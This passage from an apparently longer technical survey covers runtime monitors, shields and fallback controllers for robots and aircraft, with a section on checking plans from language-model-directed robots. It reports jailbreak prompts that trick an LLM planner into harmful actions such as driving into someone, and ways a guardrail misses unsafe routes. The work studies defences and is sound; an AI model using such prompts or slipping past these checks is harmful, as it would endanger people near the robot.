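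### True, false and not yet known

A property in temporal logic usually concerns the whole future, and a monitor has only seen the events so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation obeys the property and "false" if none does. Otherwise it is "inconclusive", or not yet known. In their example, a program must not start any parallel tasks, called threads, until it has finished initialising:

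¬*spawn* U *init*

The verdict is unknown until a thread starts or initialisation finishes. It becomes false if a thread starts first, but if initialisation finishes first, it becomes true and the monitor can stop. Bauer and colleagues' monitors give a final verdict at the earliest event that makes it certain.

A monitor can detect a violation of the permission property, but it can never prove that the robot will always obey the property. Even after a year without an alarm, the robot could still enter without permission.

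For some properties, a monitor can never reach a verdict of true or false. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Whatever the monitor has recorded so far, the drone might make endless further visits or none. "Every request eventually gets an answer" has the same problem, since a missing answer might still come and a later request might go unanswered. Engineers can solve this by adding a time limit. If every request needs an answer within ten seconds, the monitor can report a violation as soon as ten seconds pass without one.

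Stability, in Qu and Veres's sense, can also be impossible to determine by observation, because variables that are still changing may soon settle and settled ones may change again. If a monitor could see the robot's whole valuation and the rules were fixed, a return to an earlier valuation after a change would prove that the reasoning cycles. But Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor usually sees only some of a system's variables, so seeing the same values twice doesn't prove a cycle.

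### The cost of building a monitor

The permission monitor is easy to write by hand. For LTL formulas in general, Bauer and colleagues use an automatic method that produces a finite-state machine, which is a table giving the next state for every state and event, with a verdict for each state. The program works as follows:

1. It builds two automata, one for the runs that obey the formula and one for the runs that break it. These can be exponentially larger than the formula.
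2. It marks the states from which an acceptable continuation exists.
3. It makes both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. This can cause a second exponential increase.
4. It combines the two and merges equivalent states.

In the worst case, a monitor needs a number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Monitors can be even larger for concurrent-system properties that ignore the order of independent events. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that their size is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it.

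Running a finished monitor takes only one table lookup per event, provided the table fits in memory, which it usually does. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

A finite-state machine with many states may need little memory. Suppose a robot may open a valve only if a door was closed exactly 20 steps earlier. The last 20 door readings can form 1,048,576 patterns, and the machine needs a separate state for each. But a program can store the readings as 20 bits and overwrite the oldest one at each step.

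Less preparation means more work during operation. Bauer and colleagues' software avoids the second exponential increase by skipping step 3 and tracking all the states each automaton could be in, which takes longer per event. Computing the exact verdict directly from a formula and a record is PSPACE-complete, according to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018). The paper describes a simpler way to assign verdicts that takes only polynomial time, but it can't always recognise a formula that is true or false whatever happens.

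### Monitors in robot middleware

ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots that use ROS, places a monitor between the robot's programs. The monitor intercepts their messages, converts each one to text and sends it to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against a specified property. In filtering mode, the monitor passes a message on only if the oracle approves it, so every check delays the message.

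*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to ROS 2 actions, which robots use for long tasks such as driving somewhere or moving an arm. One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, then reports on progress and the result. Paltrinieri and Ferrando timed actions with and without monitoring on a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor, using a task that calculates Fibonacci numbers and sending each goal as soon as the previous one finished. With a single pair of programs, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.77 seconds with monitoring instead of 0.88, or almost 20 milliseconds more per action. Across all 7,600 test settings, the median slowdown was 6.5 times.

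The slowdown would be much smaller for real tasks, since a robot takes seconds to cross a room. But the tests did not include the time needed to evaluate properties, because the oracle approved every message without evaluating any. They also never had two goals active at once. Messages from simultaneous goals would have to queue, because all the messages that a monitor intercepts share one connection to the oracle.

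Recording messages delays them much less than intercepting them does. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) cites an average delay of 0.0033 milliseconds per message for a tool that logs ROS 2 traffic without checking it. Most of ROSMonitoring's delay therefore probably comes from converting messages and waiting for the oracle.

In return for the delay, the monitor can stop an action before it starts. Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm, using three properties:

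- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- It must reject new arm movements while it is driving.
- It must reject commands to open its gripper while it is driving.

In one scenario, the robot received a command to open its gripper while carrying a box. It dropped the box when the monitor was off, but kept hold of it and drove on when the monitor was running. The monitor had to return a valid rejection, because the program that sent the command would otherwise have kept waiting for a reply.

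These properties still allow the arm to move while the robot drives. Suppose the robot receives a command to unfold its arm, then a command to drive before the arm has left its folded position. The monitor accepts the first command because the robot isn't driving yet, and the second because the arm is still folded. To prevent this, engineers would have to add another property, such as one requiring the arm to be still when the robot starts driving.

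A monitor can also give wrong verdicts if messages arrive in the wrong order. In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) checked six properties of a drone's battery warning system, whose three programs ran at 10, 25 and 35 cycles per second. Monitoring appeared to add negligible delay, but messages from different sources often arrived out of order, which caused frequent false alarms.

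The researchers could restore the order by holding every message until at least one had arrived from each source. This removed the false alarms but caused long delays, because one source sent nothing until the 60th battery reading. At 25 readings per second, the earliest messages must have waited about two seconds. A designer could shorten such waits by having every source send messages at regular intervals, even when it has nothing to report.

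### Monitors in aircraft

NASA uses a tool named Copilot, which turns a description of a monitor into C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that this code contains no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory. It stores only as much history as the property being checked needs, so a monitor that averages the last five temperatures stores five numbers. It should therefore be much easier to prove a maximum time per step for this code than for the planner of Chandler and colleagues.

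Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they gave warnings before potentially dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Evidence that their time and memory use was bounded came from randomised tests and measurements, not a proof. Scott and colleagues did prove that a monitor's C code raises the same alarms as its original description, assuming that the compiler and their proof tools work correctly. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Munoz and colleagues, 2020) describes a related NASA project in which engineers write requirements in structured English and software translates them into Copilot monitors for unmanned aircraft.

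Another tool, R2U2, has run on the knee joint of NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut 2. Its temporal operators all have time limits, so every formula gets a verdict within a known number of steps. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, show how to calculate in advance how much memory it needs. R2U2 splits a formula into parts and gives each part a queue for its verdicts. If one part always has its verdict immediately but must wait up to ten steps for the part it combines with, its queue needs 11 places. Aurandt and colleagues also reduced the number of instructions for some operators, for example from eight to two for "exclusive or". While writing correctness proofs, they found several errors in earlier versions, including one that made a queue with a single place always appear empty.

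A monitor can avoid slowing the flight computer by running on separate hardware. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a version of the R2U2 monitor that ran on an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits) already part of an unmanned aircraft. The monitor read sensor values from the aircraft's data bus without writing anything to it.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, also used an FPGA, a Xilinx ZC702 board, for a monitor they designed for an unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. The helicopter's sensors deliver up to 100 readings per second. The monitor's three sets of properties check for implausible readings, disagreement between sensors, and crossings of a 12-sided boundary, or geofence. The chip design software reported that each set needs at most 600 bytes of memory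 and about 2.1 watts. But each uses between 46 and 71 percent of the chip's look-up tables, which are its basic logic circuits, so all three would probably not fit on one chip. More complicated properties on an FPGA mainly take up more of the chip, because its circuits work in parallel.

Some of these checks run only once a second, including one that raises an alarm if the GPS has sent fewer than ten readings in the last three seconds. Running a check less often saves computation, but the monitor may detect a fault up to a second late.

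More recently, in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) worked with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, using the same monitoring language, RTLola. They ran a monitor during a test flight of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. The monitor sent its verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station and had no control over the aircraft. One property in the project requires a remote-control computer to switch to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing contact with the main one.

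### Looking up safe actions

A monitor for "the robot never hits a wall" can report a collision, but it can't prevent one without information about where each action leads. A shield gets this information from a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields for programs that learn by trial and error. At each step, the shield either removes the unsafe actions before the program chooses or replaces the program's choice if it is unsafe.

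For example, suppose a robot is driving down a corridor towards a wall. The corridor is divided into cells, and the robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can speed up by one, keep its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves. Engineers can compute the shield backwards from the collisions:

1. Mark every state in which all actions cause a collision. One is speed 2 with no free cells ahead, because the robot still moves one cell if it brakes.
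2. Mark every state in which all actions lead to a collision or a marked state. One is speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to the state marked in step 1.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to mark.
4. For each unmarked state, store the actions that lead to neither a collision nor a marked state.

When the robot is moving at speed 2 with five free cells ahead, the shield forbids speeding up. If the robot sped up, it wouldn't hit the wall for another two steps, but it could no longer avoid the collision. A check that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the robot to speed up.

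During operation, the robot just looks up its current state in the table. With 100 distances, four speeds and three actions, the table needs 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. The table grows quickly when other things can move. If one other vehicle can also be in 400 states, it needs 60 kilobytes, and with three such vehicles it needs 9.6 gigabytes. The lookup would still be fast, but Chandler and colleagues' Raspberry Pi has only one gigabyte of memory. Preparation would also take longer, with a single pass through the largest table taking about seven hours at an assumed 1 microsecond per state.

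Sometimes a formula can replace the table. In the corridor, an action that results in speed *v* is safe exactly when the robot has at least *v*(*v* + 1)/2 free cells ahead of it before it moves. The robot can check this with almost no memory. Finding such a formula and proving it correct is much harder when several vehicles affect one another.

### Computing a shield during operation

Online shielding avoids the full table by computing safe actions only for the decisions the robot is about to face. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the computation starts as soon as the robot leaves one decision point and must finish before it reaches the next. If the decision points are junctions 2 metres apart, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second has two seconds for the computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this makes the method suitable for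 large, changing or unknown environments, where engineers couldn't prepare a table in advance.

The program has to allow for everything other vehicles might do before the robot arrives. If each vehicle could then be in any of 50 places, there are 50 cases for one vehicle and 125,000 for three. Online shielding needs little memory, but it again has to meet a deadline, so the robot needs a safe default in case the computation doesn't finish in time.

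The shield in the 2020 paper deals with risks rather than certainties. It compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action and blocks the action if its risk is too high in comparison. It never blocks the safest action, even if that action is dangerous, so the shield alone doesn't guarantee a low risk.

### Warning before a violation

A monitor may report a violation only after it has happened. For example, if the property is that a robot arm never moves while a person is within reach, the monitor detects a violation only once the arm is already moving. Checking commands before they take effect, as ROSMonitoring does, avoids this for actions the robot chooses, but not for dangers from other sources, such as a person stepping forward.

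In the helicopter project, the monitor reported that the aircraft had crossed the geofence. For Volocopter, Baumeister and colleagues extended the geofence monitor to estimate the time until a crossing, so that it could warn the pilot earlier. Engineers can also get earlier warnings by including a safety margin in the property being monitored.

Scott and colleagues implemented a similar prediction in Copilot to keep drones clear of other aircraft. If **s** is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is

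*t* = −(**s** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

The monitor raises an alarm if a horizontal condition and a similar condition for altitude both hold. The horizontal condition holds if the aircraft are already too close, or if they would be too close at their closest approach, *t* seconds from now, and *t* is below a set limit. Suppose another aircraft at the same altitude is 3,000 metres ahead and 200 metres to one side, and is approaching at 100 metres per second. It will pass 200 metres away in 30 seconds. With limits of 500 metres and 35 seconds, the monitor would already have raised the alarm. The calculation assumes neither aircraft turns or changes speed.

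A monitor can also report how close a property is to failing. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a monitor for ROS that publishes this as a number called robustness. If a robot must stay at least 2 metres from people, a distance of 2.3 metres gives a robustness of 0.3, and 1.8 metres gives −0.2. The robot can slow down as the number approaches zero.

The safety margin has to cover the distance the robot travels during sensing, checking and stopping, or until a backup controller takes over. If the check runs once a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel up to a metre further before the monitor detects the danger.

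Sensor errors can make a monitor warn too early or too late. In a test in an enclosed yard, Baumeister and colleagues found errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in speeds calculated from GPS. A monitor set to warn five seconds before a crossing should warn when an aircraft approaching at 2 metres per second is 10 metres from its geofence. If the GPS shows 3.5 metres per second, the monitor calculates less than three seconds at that distance and will have warned too early. If the GPS shows 0.5, the monitor calculates 20 seconds and will warn much too late. Engineers can allow for this by adding the largest expected error to the measured speed, but the monitor will then give more false alarms.

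## Robots directed by language models and learned policies

The aircraft monitors compare numbers such as position and speed with limits that engineers set in advance. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary English is harder to check this way. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it) turns the instruction into a plan, and the people who write the safety rules can't know which rooms, objects and people will be on the robot's map when the instruction arrives. Software therefore has to translate both the plan and the rules into the same symbols before a checker can compare them. In published timings the comparison takes less than a millisecond, but the result can be worthless if the translation is wrong.

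### From an instruction to a verdict

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a checker that stands between a planner and the robot. They tested it with SPINE, a planner that uses the language model GPT-4o. The whole process works like this:

1. The robot's software keeps a map in the form of a graph. Its nodes are regions where the robot can drive and objects it has detected, and its edges show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object.
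2. The planner's language model receives the instruction and the map, and returns a list of calls to the robot's functions, such as *goto(lab)*.
3. A second language model receives the map, the list of functions and a few general rules in English, such as "avoid hazardous areas". It writes LTL formulas that apply these rules to this particular map. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't talk it into weakening the rules.
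4. A program treats each function call, together with its argument, as a predicate, which here is a statement that is true at some steps of the plan and false at the others. The plan becomes a sequence of predicates.
5. The program turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the sequence through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard withholds the plan and returns the safety formulas in its place.

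Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, put a short plan through this process. The robot has to map a laboratory, L, and must never enter a construction area, C. SPINE's plan is *goto(L)*, *map_region(L)*. The rule is

G ¬*goto(C)*

where G means "at every moment". Its automaton needs two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact", moves to "broken" if *goto(C)* is ever true, and stays there. Neither step of the plan is *goto(C)*, so the automaton ends in "intact" and the plan passes.

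Other rules depend on how the plan ends. To stop a robot from blocking a doorway *d*, the language model can write

G (*goto(d)* → F ¬*goto(d)*)

where F means "now or at some later moment". A plan that ends with *goto(d)* breaks this rule, and a plan that continues to another region obeys it. A monitor could never give a final verdict on such a property, but RoboGuard can, because it treats the plan as complete.

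Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last step never passes a plan that breaks the formulas. The proof doesn't cover the formulas themselves or the map.

### A safe plan with an unsafe route

In the laboratory example, the only route to L leads through C. The plan passes the check because it specifies only the destination and leaves the route to the navigation software, so *goto(C)* never appears in the sequence. If the robot carried out the plan, it would drive through C even though the rule is correct, the map shows the construction area, and the automaton works as intended.

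GARV fills in the missing steps. For each function, it needs a description of every route and side effect that the robot's software might produce. Das and colleagues call this description an action contract. With this contract, the plan becomes *goto(C)*, *goto(L)*, *map_region(L)*, and the automaton rejects it at the first step.

If the navigation software could take any of several routes, GARV has to check all of them. In one test case, two routes were equally short but only one was safe. The software had selected the safe route, so a check of that route alone would pass, even though the software might select the unsafe one next time. GARV therefore searches combinations of the robot's location, the automaton's state and the current step of the plan. A map with 100 regions, a two-state automaton and a two-step plan have at most 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 combinations. If the robot can follow a prescribed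 route, GARV can also look for the shortest safe one.

If a region is always forbidden, it is easier to delete it from the map and calculate the shortest remaining route. When Das and colleagues did this, they got the same result as GARV in all 90 comparisons. The larger search is useful for rules that depend on earlier events, such as a rule that the robot may enter C only after passing a checkpoint.

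Das and colleagues first tested the approach on 28 plans they wrote themselves, 12 of which had a hidden hazard like the one above. All 12 passed the check without the extra steps and failed it with them. The 14 safe plans passed either way, and the two openly unsafe plans failed either way. The results confirm that the method finds the hazards it targets, but they don't show how common such hazards are, because the researchers deliberately included them in the plans.

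They then ran 14 instructions through SPINE and RoboGuard on four maps. The language model wrote the correct rule about the construction area for every map, but RoboGuard still passed two plans whose routes broke that rule. It blocked two other unsafe plans and passed five safe ones. The remaining five cases produced no verdict because SPINE's *inspect* function takes two arguments, an object and a question, and the checker expected only one. A robot also needs a safe response for when an error like this leaves it without a verdict.

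### Where the delay comes from

On the 28 plans, RoboGuard's check took an average of 0.54 milliseconds for the original version and 0.69 milliseconds for the version with the extra steps, which raised the average plan length from 1.21 to 2.86 actions. Das and colleagues timed each case once, so the spread is unknown, and they always checked the original first. The times exclude adding the extra steps, building the automaton, looking for a safe route and calling the language models.

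The route calculations, at least, probably take little time. In a separate simulation on maps with 100 regions, searching all the permitted routes took a median of 0.355 milliseconds when only the shortest were allowed and 1.989 milliseconds when routes could be up to four steps longer. Finding a safe route took 2.165 milliseconds when the longer routes were allowed.

Language models are much slower. RoboGuard calls one once to write its rules, using about 4,330 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and output. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that this is light enough for a robot's control loop, but they report the number of tokens, not how long the call takes.

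For a measured delay, we can look at a robot that searches buildings for everyday objects. In *IntentNav*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to select the robot's next waypoint. They timed the decisions of a wheeled robot over 20 searches, with the model running on a laptop:

| Step | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|
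| Updating the map | 53.7 |
| Finding possible waypoints | 68.6 |
| Drawing the map for the model | 3.0 |
| Running the model | 1,279.1 |
| Whole decision | 1,404.4 |

IntentNav doesn't include a formal check. Adding one that takes 0.69 milliseconds would make each decision take about 0.05 percent longer. The check's time and IntentNav's decision time were measured on different systems and computers, but no plausible difference in hardware would make the check a large part of the total.

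The robot keeps moving while the model chooses the next waypoint. Each decision starts when the robot is half a metre from its current waypoint, which leaves about 1.85 seconds at its average speed of 0.27 metres per second. The model needs about 712 milliseconds plus 60 milliseconds for each possible waypoint, so with more than about 17 of them the robot would arrive before the decision was ready.

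RoboGuard could hide its delay in a similar way. The model that writes the rules doesn't need the plan, so it could run alongside the planner or whenever the map changes. Only the automaton check would then have to run between planning and acting. But the rules may describe an out-of-date map. In a trial on a physical robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about them and let the robot explore. It added a rule about people after the robot detected a person. If writing that rule took as long as a decision in IntentNav, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1.4 metres under the old rules.

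### Mistakes in the rules

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to trick the planner into harmful behaviour, such as driving into someone. In simulation, the most effective prompts succeeded 92.3 percent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The remaining failures occurred when the second language model left out a rule or wrote the wrong one, so a faster automaton wouldn't have prevented them. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

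They also changed how that model worked while keeping the automaton check the same. In an office building, 4.3 percent of the attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas. Without this reasoning, 12.8 percent succeeded, and 25.7 percent did when the model's output was also more random. Skipping the reasoning saves time because the model generates less text, but here it roughly tripled the share of attacks that succeeded.

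The generated rules can also contradict one another. If no plan can satisfy all the formulas, the automaton can't end in an accepting state, and RoboGuard will reject every plan. This is better than passing an unsafe plan, but a robot that is already blocking an emergency exit may need permission to move.

### Verifiers that learn from data

Many newer robots have no list of named steps to check. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, usually in batches called chunks. An automaton can't check whether joint angles count as "harming someone" unless other software first links the two. Several groups have therefore trained a second neural network to evaluate the first.

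*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict what the robot's cameras should show if its commands work as intended. Another network compares the predictions with the actual images and calculates a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the policy generates new commands.

In one illustration, a chunk contains 50 commands, one every 100 milliseconds, and an object slips in the gripper at step 15. Without the verifier, the robot continues until the chunk ends at step 50. The verifier raises an alarm at step 20, and the new commands take over at step 23, less than a second after the slip. The policy needs those three steps because its median latency is 286 milliseconds. If a call takes longer than the allotted 300 milliseconds, the robot discards the new commands whose time has already passed.

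The verifier itself finishes at least 95% of its checks within one 100-millisecond step. Up to one check in 20 could still be late, which at ten checks per second would average one every two seconds.

CheckVLA sets its threshold with a statistical method called conformal calibration. Suppose engineers record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs and put the threshold at the 95th score from the bottom. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold and causing a false alarm. (CheckVLA first adjusts the scores for how far the run has progressed.)

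This limits false alarms in runs that would have succeeded, but not missed failures, and Liu and colleagues state that it is not a general safety guarantee. When they disturbed the robot in simulation, CheckVLA reacted in time to 77.9 percent of the failures, compared with 48.6 percent for a version that didn't take the robot's commands into account. CheckVLA missed the remaining failures or detected them too late for a repair. Liu and colleagues haven't tested it on a physical robot.

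Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, use a learned verifier before the robot acts. Their policy generates four candidate chunks, and a small network ranks them by how well they continue the robot's recent movements. The network can also guide the policy while it generates the candidates. They ran 30 trials of each method on three tasks with a physical robot:

| Method | Delay per chunk (ms) | Bottle into bag | Moving a cup | Pouring water |
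|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 94.8 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 40.5 |
| With ranking | 118.9 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 69.8 |
| With ranking and guidance | 159.9 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 68.0 |

The last three columns are average scores for completing parts of the task. Scores varied so much between trials that only the improvement in pouring water is clear. Ranking adds 24 milliseconds to every chunk, whatever the task. The robot carries out 15 commands per second, so the delay is two commands, the same as for the policy alone. Guidance increases the delay to three commands without a clear benefit in these trials.

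### Why a learned score isn't a proof

Wang and colleagues train their verifier only to compare candidates. It always selects the one with the best score, even if all four would spill the water. Generating more candidates doesn't reliably help. In two of three simulated tests, the robot did worse with 16 candidates than with four. The researchers suggest that a larger set contains more poor candidates, which makes ranking harder for an imperfect verifier.

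Much larger models also make mistakes as judges. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra images from before and after a robot's actions, along with the intended result of each action. The model's verdicts of success or failure matched human labels for 79.25 percent of 400 actions. Since 66 percent of the actions were failures, always answering "failed" would have scored 66 percent. Agreement rose above 90 percent after the annotators reviewed the cases where the model disagreed with them and often accepted its verdict. Because they reviewed only those cases, the review could hardly have lowered agreement.

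Accuracy fell to 25.25 percent when Du and colleagues withheld the purpose of each action, because the model labelled most actions as impossible to judge. A learned judge, like an automaton, depends on someone correctly stating what should happen.

RoboGuard's proof and CheckVLA's score also fail in different ways. The proof covers every possible plan, including those designed to evade RoboGuard's checks, provided that the formulas, the map and the translation are right. An engineer can examine each of these conditions separately. CheckVLA's score of 77.9 percent is an average over the disturbances tested. It gives little information about any one failure, and it could be much lower in an unfamiliar kitchen or with a different camera. The policy and its verifier may also make the same mistake, for instance if glare hides the object from both.

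If two verifiers each miss 20 percent of failures, together they miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if they always miss the same failures. Their individual success rates are therefore not enough to calculate the combined rate. Engineers also have to measure how much the errors overlap, and attackers or unusual conditions can change that overlap.

### Proving properties of the network itself

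A robot could avoid relying on a second network if engineers could prove what the first one will do. For some networks they can. The simplest case is a network of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed to

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

where the sensor reading *x* lies between 0 and 2, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates a range for each unit. The first unit gives a value from 0 to 2 and the second a value from 0 to 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. This takes about as much work as running the network, but it doesn't prove the property, because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same *x*.

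We can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at most 1, the second unit is off and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both units are on and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The speed therefore never exceeds 1. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each added unit can double the number of cases, so with 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

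Good algorithms rule out most cases without examining them, but probably none can do so for every network. To see why, take any logical formula made of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For this clause, add the unit

ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*)

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is zero exactly when the clause is true. Adding ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x* penalises values between 0 and 1, because this term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can reach zero exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

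So deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a certain output is at least as hard as satisfiability. The problem is also in NP, because a program can check a "yes" answer quickly when given a list of which units are on. It is therefore NP-complete. Proving that a forbidden output never occurs is coNP-complete, like checking a robot's rules against every combination of undecided readings. A particular network may still be easy to verify, especially over a small range of inputs.

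RoboGuard's automaton, like a monitor, takes one step for each action in a plan, so the time to check the plan does not depend on the size of the model behind it. A proof about the network has to deal with its units, so the time it takes does depend on the network's size. Wang and colleagues report that their verifier has 3.9 million parameters, less than 0.15 percent of the policy's size, which means the policy has more than 2.6 billion. Running the policy on one set of images takes 94.8 milliseconds, but a proof would have to cover every set of images the robot might receive. Policies of this kind also contain operations other than ReLU, such as multiplying the outputs of units by one another, which need further methods.

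Engineers must state a property mathematically before they can prove that a network satisfies it, even if they have unlimited computing time. They can do this for a small network whose inputs are distances and speeds, because "the obstacle is less than 2 metres away" is a condition on one number. But nobody has a formula for all the images that show a person within reach of the robot's arm. For a large policy, it is usually more practical to check the commands it produces, for example by calculating where they could take the robot before it can stop.

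## Fallback controllers and late verdicts

Any check that runs during operation can finish too late. The processor may be busy, the scene may contain more people than usual, or a language model may take three seconds instead of one. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do if no verdict arrives by the deadline. It can stop, proceed with the unchecked plan, or finish the last plan that passed the check.

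### Three rules for a missed deadline

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second, makes two decisions a second and gets one verdict in 100 too late. If it stops whenever a verdict is late, it stops about every 50 seconds. With braking and acceleration of 2 m/s², each stop adds at least a second of travel time, or about 2 percent of the robot's working time. That is a minor delay in an empty corridor, but in other places stopping is itself dangerous. A car that brakes on a motorway may cause a collision, and a household robot that freezes while reaching for a rolling glass lets it fall off the table.

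If the robot proceeds instead, it loses no time but sometimes carries out a plan that the check would have rejected. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and lateness is unrelated to danger, the robot carries out an unsafe plan about once in 14 hours. But measurements of Baidu's driving software suggest that checks tend to be slowest in crowded scenes, so late plans may be more likely to be unsafe. If one late plan in ten is unsafe, the robot carries out an unsafe plan about every eight minutes.

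When a verdict is late, the robot can usually finish its last verified plan without any loss, because the next verdict tends to arrive before that plan runs out. This rule works only if every plan ends in a safe state. For example, a three-second plan could pass a check for collisions during those three seconds but end with the robot half a metre from a wall and still moving towards it at 2 metres per second. The robot needs a metre to brake, so without another verdict it would hit the wall. The check would have rejected the plan if every plan had to include braking to a standstill.

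If the robot starts at rest in a safe place and only begins plans that have passed the check and end in a safe state, it always has a plan it can finish safely. It switches to the next plan if that plan passes in time and otherwise finishes the current one, so a late verdict has the same effect as a rejection. The motor controller should already hold the commands for the safe ending, because a crashed program can't report that it is late.

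### The latest switching point

We can work out how late a verdict may be for a robot driving towards a wall. Let *d* be the free distance at the moment of the sensor reading, *v* the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *T* the total delay, from the reading until the brakes take effect. The robot covers *vT* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it stops in time if

*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

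With braking of 2 m/s², the required free distances are:

| Total delay (s) | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 m | 1.2 m |
| 1 | 1.25 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 3.25 m | 7 m |

The SPIN system needed about three seconds for each check. With only 1.2 metres free, a robot with that delay would have to slow down to 0.39 metres per second.

The same formula gives the latest switching point, which is the last moment at which the robot can still begin to brake:

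*t* = (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

A robot moving at 2 metres per second with 10 metres free has 4.5 seconds after the reading before its fallback controller must take over. If it starts a new check every half second, it has time for several attempts, so one late verdict does no harm. With 3 metres free, it has one second.

If a person is walking towards the robot at speed *w*, the robot also needs room for the distance the person covers before the robot stops, which is *w*(*T* + *v*/*a*). At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the 1.2 metres in the table become 2.85, and the 7 metres become 13.

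### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture puts the fallback in a separate, simpler controller. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems while they run, and its use in aerospace to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. A complex controller does the work but may contain errors. A formally verified safety controller can keep the machine safe but performs less well. A decision module chooses between the two controllers.

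The decision module checks whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over permanently. If so, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over immediately. A state is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine safe from there. This test ensures that a machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

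For the robot and the wall, the safety controller only brakes, so a state is recoverable if *d* is at least *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose the control interval is 0.1 s and the complex controller can accelerate by at most 1 m/s². A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 0.205 m in the next interval and reach 2.1 m/s. It would then need 1.1025 m to stop, so the decision module must switch if the free distance is below about 1.31 m. This test takes a few multiplications, however large the complex controller is. If the complex controller is late, the decision module uses the safety controller's command, which is ready in every interval.

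Real machines rarely have such a simple formula. One established method solves linear matrix inequalities, a type of optimisation problem, before deployment to find a set of states that the machine can never leave while the safety controller is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* mentions that engineers have used this method for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16. The set may be much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, in which case the decision module switches earlier than it needs to. Research on Simplex continues with papers such as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which considers systems with several candidate controllers.

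### Reachability within a time limit

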